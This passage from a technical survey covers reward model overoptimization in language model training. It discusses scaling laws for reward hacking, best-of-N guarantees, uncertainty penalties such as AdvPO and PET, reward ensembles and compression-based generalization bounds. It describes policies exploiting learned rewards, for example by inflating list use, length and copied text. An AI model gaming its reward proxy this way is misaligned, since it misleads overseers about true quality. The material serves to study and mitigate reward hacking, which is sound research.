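Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the gold model had labelled, then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

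The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-N followed

gain = d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the size and training data of the smaller model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. For policy training the formula was d · (a − b · log d), and the policy had to move much further from its starting point for the same gain. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

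They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Average error was therefore somewhat informative about the optimised policy in their experiments, although the worst-case theorems show that it cannot guarantee a good one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same kind of curve for policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fits the policy-training formula to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

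*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the gold-model design with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. The learned reward models had 44 million parameters, and in some runs the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. In several runs the gold score rose and then fell as N increased. In others the learned reward conflicted with the gold model throughout, and the best choice was not to optimise at all.

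They also state a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score are good, that the top 0.001% are also good, and that all others are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time for N = 1, 60% for N = 3, 0.1% for N = 100 and almost always for N = 1,000,000, so the expected true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rank increases.

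An imperfect reward model does not have to produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which leaves every ranking correct.

Gold-model experiments measure disagreement between two networks, so tasks with checkable answers provide better evidence. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and selected among them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. For all three language models tested (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B), the average score of the selected answer kept rising with N, the number of answers to choose from, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

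More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM))),

where q is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2qM normal draws. If q = 1 and K is not the limiting factor, doubling the limit that applies at 1,000 comparisons would take 8 trillion.

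The independence assumption rules out generalising from compared answers to similar ones, which is the purpose of kernels and networks. The peak gold score nevertheless grew similarly slowly in the experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested N up to 8,192 on new prompts. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

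### When best-of-N is provably good

With a well-chosen N, best-of-N comes with guarantees. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and assume that its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is ε. Let C measure how well the reference policy covers a better policy. It is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times more likely that policy is to give them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N relative to the better policy is at most

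C/N + √N · ε.

The first term falls with N because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term is the factor-N rule's limit on the root-mean-square error of the selected answers. It also limits their average absolute error, which is never larger than the root-mean-square error. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, ε is 0.011. At N = 1,000, the limit is 0.35 and the true average absolute error is 0.10.

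With the best choice of N, best-of-N has regret of order (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot in general improve on this dependence on ε, and that no method can guarantee regret below ¼ · √(Cε²). For C = 16 and ε = 0.011, (Cε²)^(1/3) is 0.12 and √(Cε²) is 0.044, so there is room for improvement. Best-of-N achieves the √(Cε²) rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the better policy is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy to give any particular answer.

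Huang and colleagues also propose a variant that reaches the better rate without this condition. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives answers below the threshold zero weight. The threshold is set by a parameter separate from the number of draws. In the example, with that parameter at 0.01, the variant returns a bad answer 0.24% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.95, however many answers it draws. On GSM8K, its performance was stable as N grew, while best-of-N's fell.

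Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that best-of-N with a well-tuned N mostly did better than this variant in those experiments, or did as well with fewer draws. To explain this, they replace the theory's squared error with e, the share of random pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, and its average true reward with the win rate, the chance that people would prefer the selected answer to one from the reference policy. Both measures depend only on rankings, as best-of-N does.

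Under these definitions, best-of-N falls short of any other policy's win rate by at most a constant times

N · e · log(1/e) + excess(N / log(1/e)),

where excess(M) is the amount of the other policy's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's. The first term is the cost of the reward model's mistakes and the second is the cost of drawing too few answers. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound for all methods that only sample and score answers, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In the example e is 0.0002. With a constant of 1, the first term is 0.17 at N = 100 and exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, beyond N = 587.

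They also give a simple variant that does not get worse as N grows. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M by score, where the developer has to choose M. This makes any event at most about M times as likely as in a single draw. With M = 100, the example's bad answers appear 1% of the time whether N is 1,000 or a million, and the average true reward is about 0.985.

A policy can have a high win rate even if it occasionally gives very harmful answers. Suppose the bad answers have a true reward of −1,000 instead of 0. The reward model still ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly, and best-of-100 still has a win rate of 98%, but its average true reward is −9, compared with 0.4 for the reference policy. A guarantee on the win rate shows that the system usually gives better answers than the reference policy, which is useful for a writing assistant, but it doesn't limit the damage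 from the 1% of answers that are bad.

All these guarantees depend on choosing N or a similar parameter, and developers cannot find the right value from the scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs true rewards for a sample of answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares true quality with score rank on a labelled audit set to decide when a larger N becomes harmful. Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one observed outcome per prompt. Their cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence limit on the improvement over the reference policy, and uses N = 1 if no limit is positive. With enough data, the chance that the chosen policy performs worse than the reference policy is at most a level that the developer sets. Larger values of N are harder to assess because fewer of the recorded answers resemble those that best-of-N would select. In their synthetic tests,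 the confidence interval was nearly nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8.

Having people judge the selected answers is more efficient than having them judge a random sample of reference answers. In the example, the random sample needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including a bad one, while a sample of answers selected by best-of-1,000 needs only 30.

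## Uncertainty penalties taken from kernel formulas

The formulas in kernel theorems can be useful even where the theorems do not apply. A developer can use them to find answers unlike those in the training comparisons and lower those answers' scores, without claiming that the true reward lies inside the error band. This penalty helps as long as answers with larger estimated uncertainties usually have larger errors, even if the estimates do not match the size of the errors. Several groups have reduced over-optimisation with such penalties or related ones. But the penalties miss wrongly scored answers that resemble the training data in the network's features.

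### The last-layer formula

A reward model's score is ŵ · φ, where φ is the output of the last hidden layer and ŵ contains the weights of the reward head. Because comparisons reveal only differences, we measure φ relative to a reference answer. Let xᵢ be the feature difference in comparison i, and let

Σ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ.

Suppose the true weights w lie in the ellipsoid (w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ) ≤ b². Writing u = Σ^(1/2)(w − ŵ) turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius b, and the error in the score becomes u · Σ^(−1/2)φ. This is largest when u points in the same direction as Σ^(−1/2)φ, so the error is at most

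b · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The square root is the last-layer uncertainty. Apart from a factor of √n, it is the coverage coefficient from the theory of linear rewards.

Suppose there are two features, the level of detail and the use of an unusual format. If 100 comparisons differ by one unit of detail, three differ by one unit of format, and λ = 1, then Σ is diagonal with entries 101 and 4. Suppose also that training gives ŵ = (1, 0.8).

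| Answer | Features | Score | Uncertainty | Score minus uncertainty (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.5, 2) | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The unfamiliar answer has the higher score, but most of that score comes from a weight that only three comparisons tested. With b = 1, the penalty puts the familiar answer first. With b below 0.70, the unfamiliar answer stays ahead, and with b above about 10, both fall below the reference answer. The penalty would also reject the unfamiliar answer if that answer were better.

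The Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method, leads to nearly the same formula. It treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the penalised training loss at ŵ. A preference comparison then gets less weight when the model predicts its outcome with high confidence. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to a head with about 512 weights on a frozen language model, the case linear theory describes best. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes the same kind of head in a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models.

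The chance that one answer's lead over another is an error depends on the shape of the uncertainty region. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates a "certified radius" for each answer, the smallest change in the head's weights that could reverse whether the answer scores above or below average. In the example, the unfamiliar answer leads the familiar one by 0.6 and their features are 2.24 apart, so the radius for reversing their order is 0.6/2.24 = 0.27. The radius would be the same if the two answers differed only in detail. But if Σ⁻¹ is the covariance of the weights, the chance that the lead is an error is 28% in the example and 0.35% when the answers differ only in detail. The certificate rules out a reversal for weight changes smaller than the radius, but it does not show that the true weights are that close.

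### Training a policy against the least favourable head

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies the last-layer formula to training language models. Its method, AdvPO, compares the policy's answers with acceptable reference answers. It trains the policy against whichever head in the ellipsoid gives the policy the smallest average lead in score over those references. This reduces the lead by b√(gᵀΣ⁻¹g), where g is the average feature difference between the two sets of answers.

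Penalising each answer separately would be harsher than AdvPO's penalty. Suppose half of a policy's answers have features (0, 2) and the other half (0, −2). Each answer has an uncertainty of 1, but an error in the format weight would raise half the scores and lower the rest by the same amount. The average feature difference is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty.

The first AdvPO experiment used the gold-model design, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter learned one. Without a KL penalty, ordinary PPO led to over-optimisation, which AdvPO largely avoided.

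They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on human comparisons of dialogue (Anthropic HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where the results conflicted or GPT-4 gave a tie. The table gives percentages of 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts, and nearly all of the rest were ties.

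| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each answer | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

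On summaries, AdvPO beat the version without reference answers by about as much as it beat ordinary PPO, so the reference answers probably account for much of the gain. AdvPO still beat PPO with the same reference answers, which is the fairer baseline, with 126 wins and 89 losses over the two datasets.

The formula also takes little compute, about 17 million multiplications per answer with 4,096 features, whereas an ensemble needs several reward models in memory.

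### Gaps in the theorem behind AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues support the formula with a theorem for infinitely wide networks. The theorem bounds the reward error by b times the last-layer uncertainty plus a constant whose value they don't state. They drop the constant when they compare answers because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit on an error that varies between answers, so this error could reverse a ranking.

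The matrix in their formula also differs from Σ because it adds up the features of individual answers, not the differences within pairs. Suppose that in 50 of 100 comparisons both answers are lists, and in the other 50 both are prose. The data contain 100 lists, so with λ = 1 their formula gives an uncertainty of 0.10 for the list feature. But no comparison sets a list against prose, so the formula with differences gives 1, the same as with no data. Under their formula, a policy could therefore switch from prose to lists with almost no penalty, even though the effect of lists on the reward is unknown.

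Finally, they chose b² by hand from 1, 5, 10 and 15, much as users of SafeOpt set its confidence bands, and the value that worked has no guarantee. The largest option gives b = 3.9. In the earlier example with 4,096 features and rewards within ±1, that is a typical penalty of about 0.8 on a training pair. The bound of Zhu and colleagues corresponds to b = 610 and a typical penalty of about 120, which would stop almost all learning.

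### Pessimistic training without an uncertainty formula

A developer can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes PET, a method for fine-tuning an ordinary reward model. At each step, best-of-N selects answers using the current scores. Training then lowers these answers' scores relative to those of reference answers. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the human choices, so scores fall most easily where the human comparisons do not support them.

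The main tests used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, and a larger language model compared the results with human summaries. Best-of-64 won 32.0% of these comparisons when it used the ordinary reward model and 39.2% when it used the pessimistic one. For policies trained with PPO, the pessimistic model made the KL penalty unnecessary.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
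|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented a collapse when there was no KL penalty, but its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary training with a KL penalty. The gain was larger on IMDB film reviews, where the policy had to write a positive continuation of a review. The model that supplied the labels also graded the results. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation.

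The accompanying theorem involves no kernel. It assumes realisability, and that training solves the whole optimisation problem. The policy's shortfall relative to any best-of-N policy that the data cover is then at most

(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(6 log(M/δ)) / (4√n),

where rewards lie within ±R, C measures coverage, and M is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to a given precision. With R = C = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is below the trivial limit of 2 only if log(M/δ) is below about 1,400. Even a linear reward with 4,096 features exceeds this, with log M at about 9,400 for a precision of 0.1 and weights and features of length up to 1. The theorem also covers only best-of-N policies. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, so the theorem does not cover the PPO policy with a divergence of 114.

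### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-N

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and penalise unfamiliar answers during best-of-N selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary answers from the language model. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the answer is unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the answer's score.

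They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model trained on OpenAssistant data. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers to GSM8K training questions, and also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in per cent.

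| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, selection worked best without the reward model, so the penalty did more there than correct a useful reward. Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. Yu and colleagues explain that many answers to easy questions are correct but not in the required format, and that the penalty filters these out.

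Random network distillation, an older method, trains one network to copy a random target network, starting from different weights. In the idealised case where both networks are linear in fixed features, training removes the difference between them in every direction that the training inputs cover and leaves the rest unchanged. The expected squared prediction error on a new input is then proportional to s(z)², the squared uncertainty in the noise-free kernel bound. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies this connection for infinitely wide networks, using the NTK.

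But random targets, which Yu and colleagues analyse in their theorem, worked poorly in the experiments. On GSM8K, they never raised peak accuracy above the reward model's own 78.9%, and accuracy at N = 512 reached at most 74.9%. Predicting the reward model's hidden states raised peak accuracy to 82.1% and gave 81.0% at N = 512.

The theorem also assumes that the answers' features follow a normal distribution, that the true reward is linear, and that the reward model errs only in directions absent from the predictor's training data. In the experiments, the predictor trained on the language model's own answers. With normally distributed features and enough of these answers, a linear predictor would learn every direction and the penalty would vanish. The penalty in the experiments therefore depends on the predictor's limits. This fits the paper's finding that larger predictors copied the hidden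 states more accurately but selected worse answers.

The theorem also does not reproduce the fall in quality that the method is meant to prevent. In its setting, the true reward from plain best-of-N keeps rising with N. If the reward model's error varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N always achieves 71% of the best possible gain. The cautious method's shortfall stays below a limit that does not depend on N, so the method must eventually do better than best-of-N. But with 4,000 unfamiliar directions of equal variance, the theorem guarantees this only for N above 10^6,000.

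### Ensembles

An ensemble of reward models estimates uncertainty from how much its models disagree. But each model's zero point is arbitrary, which would distort the comparison. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

One study pretrained T5 models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when they were used for best-of-16 selection, models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half of the time on both preference datasets.

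Ensembles of five models did better than single models, especially when the members differed in pretraining. On summaries, with the largest models and a still larger reward model as judge, best-of-64 beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as subtracting a penalty for disagreement, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging out individual errors.

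Ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. In a task that involved summarising posts, the summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the original. In another task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members of an ensemble gave these changes higher rewards, so the disagreement between members could not be used to detect the problem.

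*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that explains this pattern. The theorem assumes that the members are independent results of the same random training process. As the number of members n grows, the true quality of the optimised policy approaches that of a policy trained against the average of all possible members, with a difference of order 1/√n. If that average is biased, the policy inherits the bias. The theorem does not show how many members are enough, because it relies on a bound with a factor as large as e^(2/β)/β for rewards within ±1, which is 4.9 billion for a KL weight of β = 0.1.

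These results also help interpret the AdvPO experiments, in which the ensemble had only three members, each less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model. AdvPO outperformed this ensemble, but that does not show that the last-layer formula would beat a strong ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

### When the features come from the same comparisons

The ellipsoid assumes that the features do not depend on the random errors in people's choices, which is false if the same comparisons also trained the features. For example, if the outcomes of 100 comparisons are coin flips, a large network can memorise them by giving each chosen answer a feature of +1 and each rejected answer −1. Every difference is then 2, so Σ = 401 for λ = 1 and the uncertainty is 0.05, although the data contain no information about quality. The two-stage design described earlier, with separate data for the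 features and the head, would solve this problem.

Splitting the data doesn't restore distinctions that training has removed. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a failure called feature collapse. A kernel method that uses those features then assigns the unfamiliar inputs as little uncertainty as the familiar ones. Training the features together with the kernel method makes feature collapse more likely.

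In the earlier example, every better answer was both correct and confident, and every worse one was neither. With 100 comparisons and fixed features for both properties, a confident wrong answer has an uncertainty of 1.41, because no comparison separated the two properties. If training keeps only the confidence feature, which is enough to predict every choice, the wrong answer has the same features as a confident correct one. Its uncertainty is then 0.05, which gives no warning that its high score is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues make the related criticism that methods based on analytic uncertainty sets, including AdvPO, account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representation.

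Even with good features, an uncertainty penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation of a property that is common in the training data. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. If lists occurred independently in the two answers, about 3,200 of the 22,000 training comparisons would have compared a list with another format. In a linear head with a separate list feature, the uncertainty for that feature would be only 0.018, so a shift from 8% to 50% lists would incur almost no penalty.

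### What success shows about the theorem

The experiments are good evidence that staying close to familiar answers reduces over-optimisation, but weak evidence for the kernel theorem. AdvPO worked with a confidence scale about 160 times smaller than the linear theory gives, and PET worked without an uncertainty formula. Many measures of novelty would pass the tests that the last-layer formula passed. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that the formula's uncertainty estimate rises with the gap between learned and true reward during training. Both grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, as does the KL divergence.

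A direct test of the theorem would measure how often the error band contains the true reward gap between a best-of-N answer and an ordinary one. A developer would first tune b on held-out comparisons, then use repeated human judgements to estimate the true gap. The test should include a second band, tuned in the same way but based only on the distance to the nearest training answer. If that simpler band did equally well, the test would give no reason to prefer the kernel formula.

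## Bounds that give a usable number for large networks

Kernel bounds mostly become vacuous because they depend on the number of features or on a norm that nobody can measure. Other bounds depend on the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. They do not require fixed features, a known norm or a realisable reward, and in 2026 one of them gave informative numbers for a language model with 4 billion weights. But they only cover average performance, usually that of a heavily compressed model, and they assume that the pretrained model did not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

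### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary image networks on 50,000 pictures from ten classes after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still learned to reproduce the random label of every training picture. On new pictures they did no better than chance, because nothing can predict a random label. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new pictures correctly.

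A bound on the gap between training error and error on new examples that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, where the gap is 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore be at least 90 points for the true labels too, which makes it useless. For a reward model large enough to memorise 100,000 coin flips, it must be at least 50 points. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) is among the papers that try to explain how networks generalise despite being able to memorise random labels. The random-label argument does not rule out kernel bounds, because the RKHS norm needed to fit the data depends on the labels.

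Nagarajan and Kolter went further in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. They showed that it can fail even when the set is limited to the models that training typically produces.

A simplified version of their linear example has 100 training examples with labels y of +1 or −1. The first entry of each input equals y, and a million other entries each contain random noise with variance 0.0002. The classifier's weights are the sum of y times the input over the training examples, so the first weight is 100. On a new example, the first entry adds 100y to the score and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 2, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in a training example, the noise adds about −200y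 and the classifier gets that example wrong.

The dataset with reversed noise is exactly as likely as the original, so a classifier trained on it is just as typical. That classifier gets every original example wrong, although its true error is almost zero. Any uniform bound that covers both classifiers must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the original data and true error.

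In this example, the misleading classifier's training error is higher than its true error. A bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the training error could still be small, and that is the direction that matters for a certificate.

### Paying for a model in bits

The compression bound has a short proof. Suppose first that someone fixes a single model before seeing any data, and let its error be the share of comparisons it ranks wrongly. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of comparisons.

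A developer chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover all the models that might have been chosen. To do this, fix a code in advance that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If model h has a string of K bits, allow the bound to fail for h with probability δ · 2^(−K). For any such code, the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

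true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Suppose a developer has a million comparisons and a reward model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. Then K is 128 billion and the bound on the gap is about 210, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the developer instead starts from a fixed pretrained model and compresses the change made by fine-tuning to 100,000 bits, the gap is at most 0.19 with δ = 0.05. With only 100,000 comparisons, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require compressing the change to about 2,900 bits, enough to store 180 weights at 16 bits each.

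The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. K bits can describe at most 2^K models, which can label the n training comparisons in at most 2^K different ways. Random labels could take any of 2^n patterns, so a model that memorises them almost certainly needs about n bits. The bound on its gap is then at least √(ln 2 / 2) = 0.59, which is above the 0.5 error rate of guessing. Real preferences have regularities that a much shorter description may capture.

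Andrew Gordon Wilson builds on this point in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that older theory already explains much of the puzzle if the bounds weight models by simplicity instead of treating them all alike. On this view, a flexible network can generalise well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. This is a good reply to the random-label experiment, but the bound does not explain why training finds a model that compresses well. To find out whether a particular model does, one has to train it and measure its compressed size in bits.

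PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea from one model to a probability distribution Q over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and the penalty becomes

√((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n)).

If Q is a single model and P gives it a probability of 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, as before. But spreading Q over many models can make the description much shorter. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained network works equally well for any value within about 0.1 of 0.5. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 takes only 2.8 bits to describe.

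### What theory has to assume about the data

Some participants in alignment discussions complain that theorists do not explain why networks learn programs that generalise. The same network can learn real labels or memorise random ones, so an explanation has to assume something about the data, which theorists seem unwilling to do. The research talk *Distribution-dependent generalization bounds for noisy, iterative learning algorithms* also argues that any explanation must depend on the data. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and objectives, and expects more from singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the weights that fit the data best.

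The compression bound partly answers this complaint. It assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and any regularity in the data shows up after training as a small K. But the bound can't be used to predict, before training, that K will be small.

Vanessa Kosoy defends theory more broadly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know how their results extend to new domains, scales and architectures. A proof about an AI design reduces the problem to checking the assumptions of a model, though it does not bring certainty. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

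By that standard, the compression bound is a better starting point than a kernel bound. A developer can investigate whether the comparisons were independent and whether the code was fixed in advance, but cannot check a limit on the norm of human preference. Kosoy also wants guarantees that cover cases where the truth lies outside the class of hypotheses, and notes that these are well developed for prediction from data but much less so for reinforcement learning. The compression bound is such a guarantee for prediction from data. Kosoy's agenda is mainly about idealised agents, so it does not yield a number for a particular reward model.

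### From handwritten digits to prompts

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy computed one of the first informative bounds for a network with far more weights than training examples. Their network had about 470,000 weights and sorted 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two groups. They searched for a wide distribution Q around the trained weights that kept the training error low. The resulting error bound was 16%, and the measured error was about 3%. The divergence was roughly 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. For a network that had memorised random labels, the same method gave a vacuous bound.

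Lotfi and colleagues later tightened compression bounds for image networks. They extended these bounds to language model pretraining in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models* (2023).

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for a good prompt, which takes far fewer bits to describe than the weights. A prompt to which a language model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. The table compares two prompts for recognising hate speech. Both bounds use 160 examples and should hold with 90% probability.

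| Prompt | Bits | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long definition of hate speech, chosen for accuracy | 120 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| "Is this hate speech?", chosen for the bound | 25 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

The short prompt did worse in training but better on the test. Its bound of 0.468 is barely better than a coin toss, though it comes from only 160 examples. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.61 for this prompt, and the published figures match the formula only with its last term halved. The published bound is still valid, because solving the underlying PAC-Bayes inequality exactly gives 0.37.

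### Bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In July 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gave the first such bounds for a language model with billions of weights trained against a program that checks answers. The paper bounds the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B on new prompts, separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

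Their first difficulty was that a language model gives random answers, and the distribution of those answers depends on the model being certified. They therefore rewrote the sampling. At each step, they divide the tokens' scores by the temperature, add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each, and take the token with the highest total. This gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling, but makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Neither the prompts nor the random numbers depend on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to both.

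They then had to make the fine-tuned model short enough to describe, which took three stages.

1. They trained a "teacher" with reinforcement learning, using a LoRA update of rank 64. The bound ignores how training found the final model, so the teacher's size costs nothing.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers, with feedback on every token. The student used TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that controls the change to each weight matrix with a few numbers. There were 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all.
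3. They rounded these numbers to five shared values and compressed the result.

The final update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. This includes 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits to record which of ten rounding schemes was chosen. The pretrained model, the random matrices that TinyLoRA uses and the choice of layers added no bits because they were fixed beforehand.

To measure accuracy, they sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts. If n is the number of training prompts, true accuracy is at least measured accuracy minus

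√(ln(3/δ) / 8,192) + (1 + 1/8) · √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(3/δ)) / (2n)).

The first term accounts for testing only 4,096 of the training prompts and is 2.2 percentage points for δ = 0.05. The factor of 1 + 1/8 accounts for using 64 sampled answers instead of the exact average, and 2 ln K is needed to mark where the compressed string ends. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published bit counts.

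| Domain | Training prompts | Bits | Points below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
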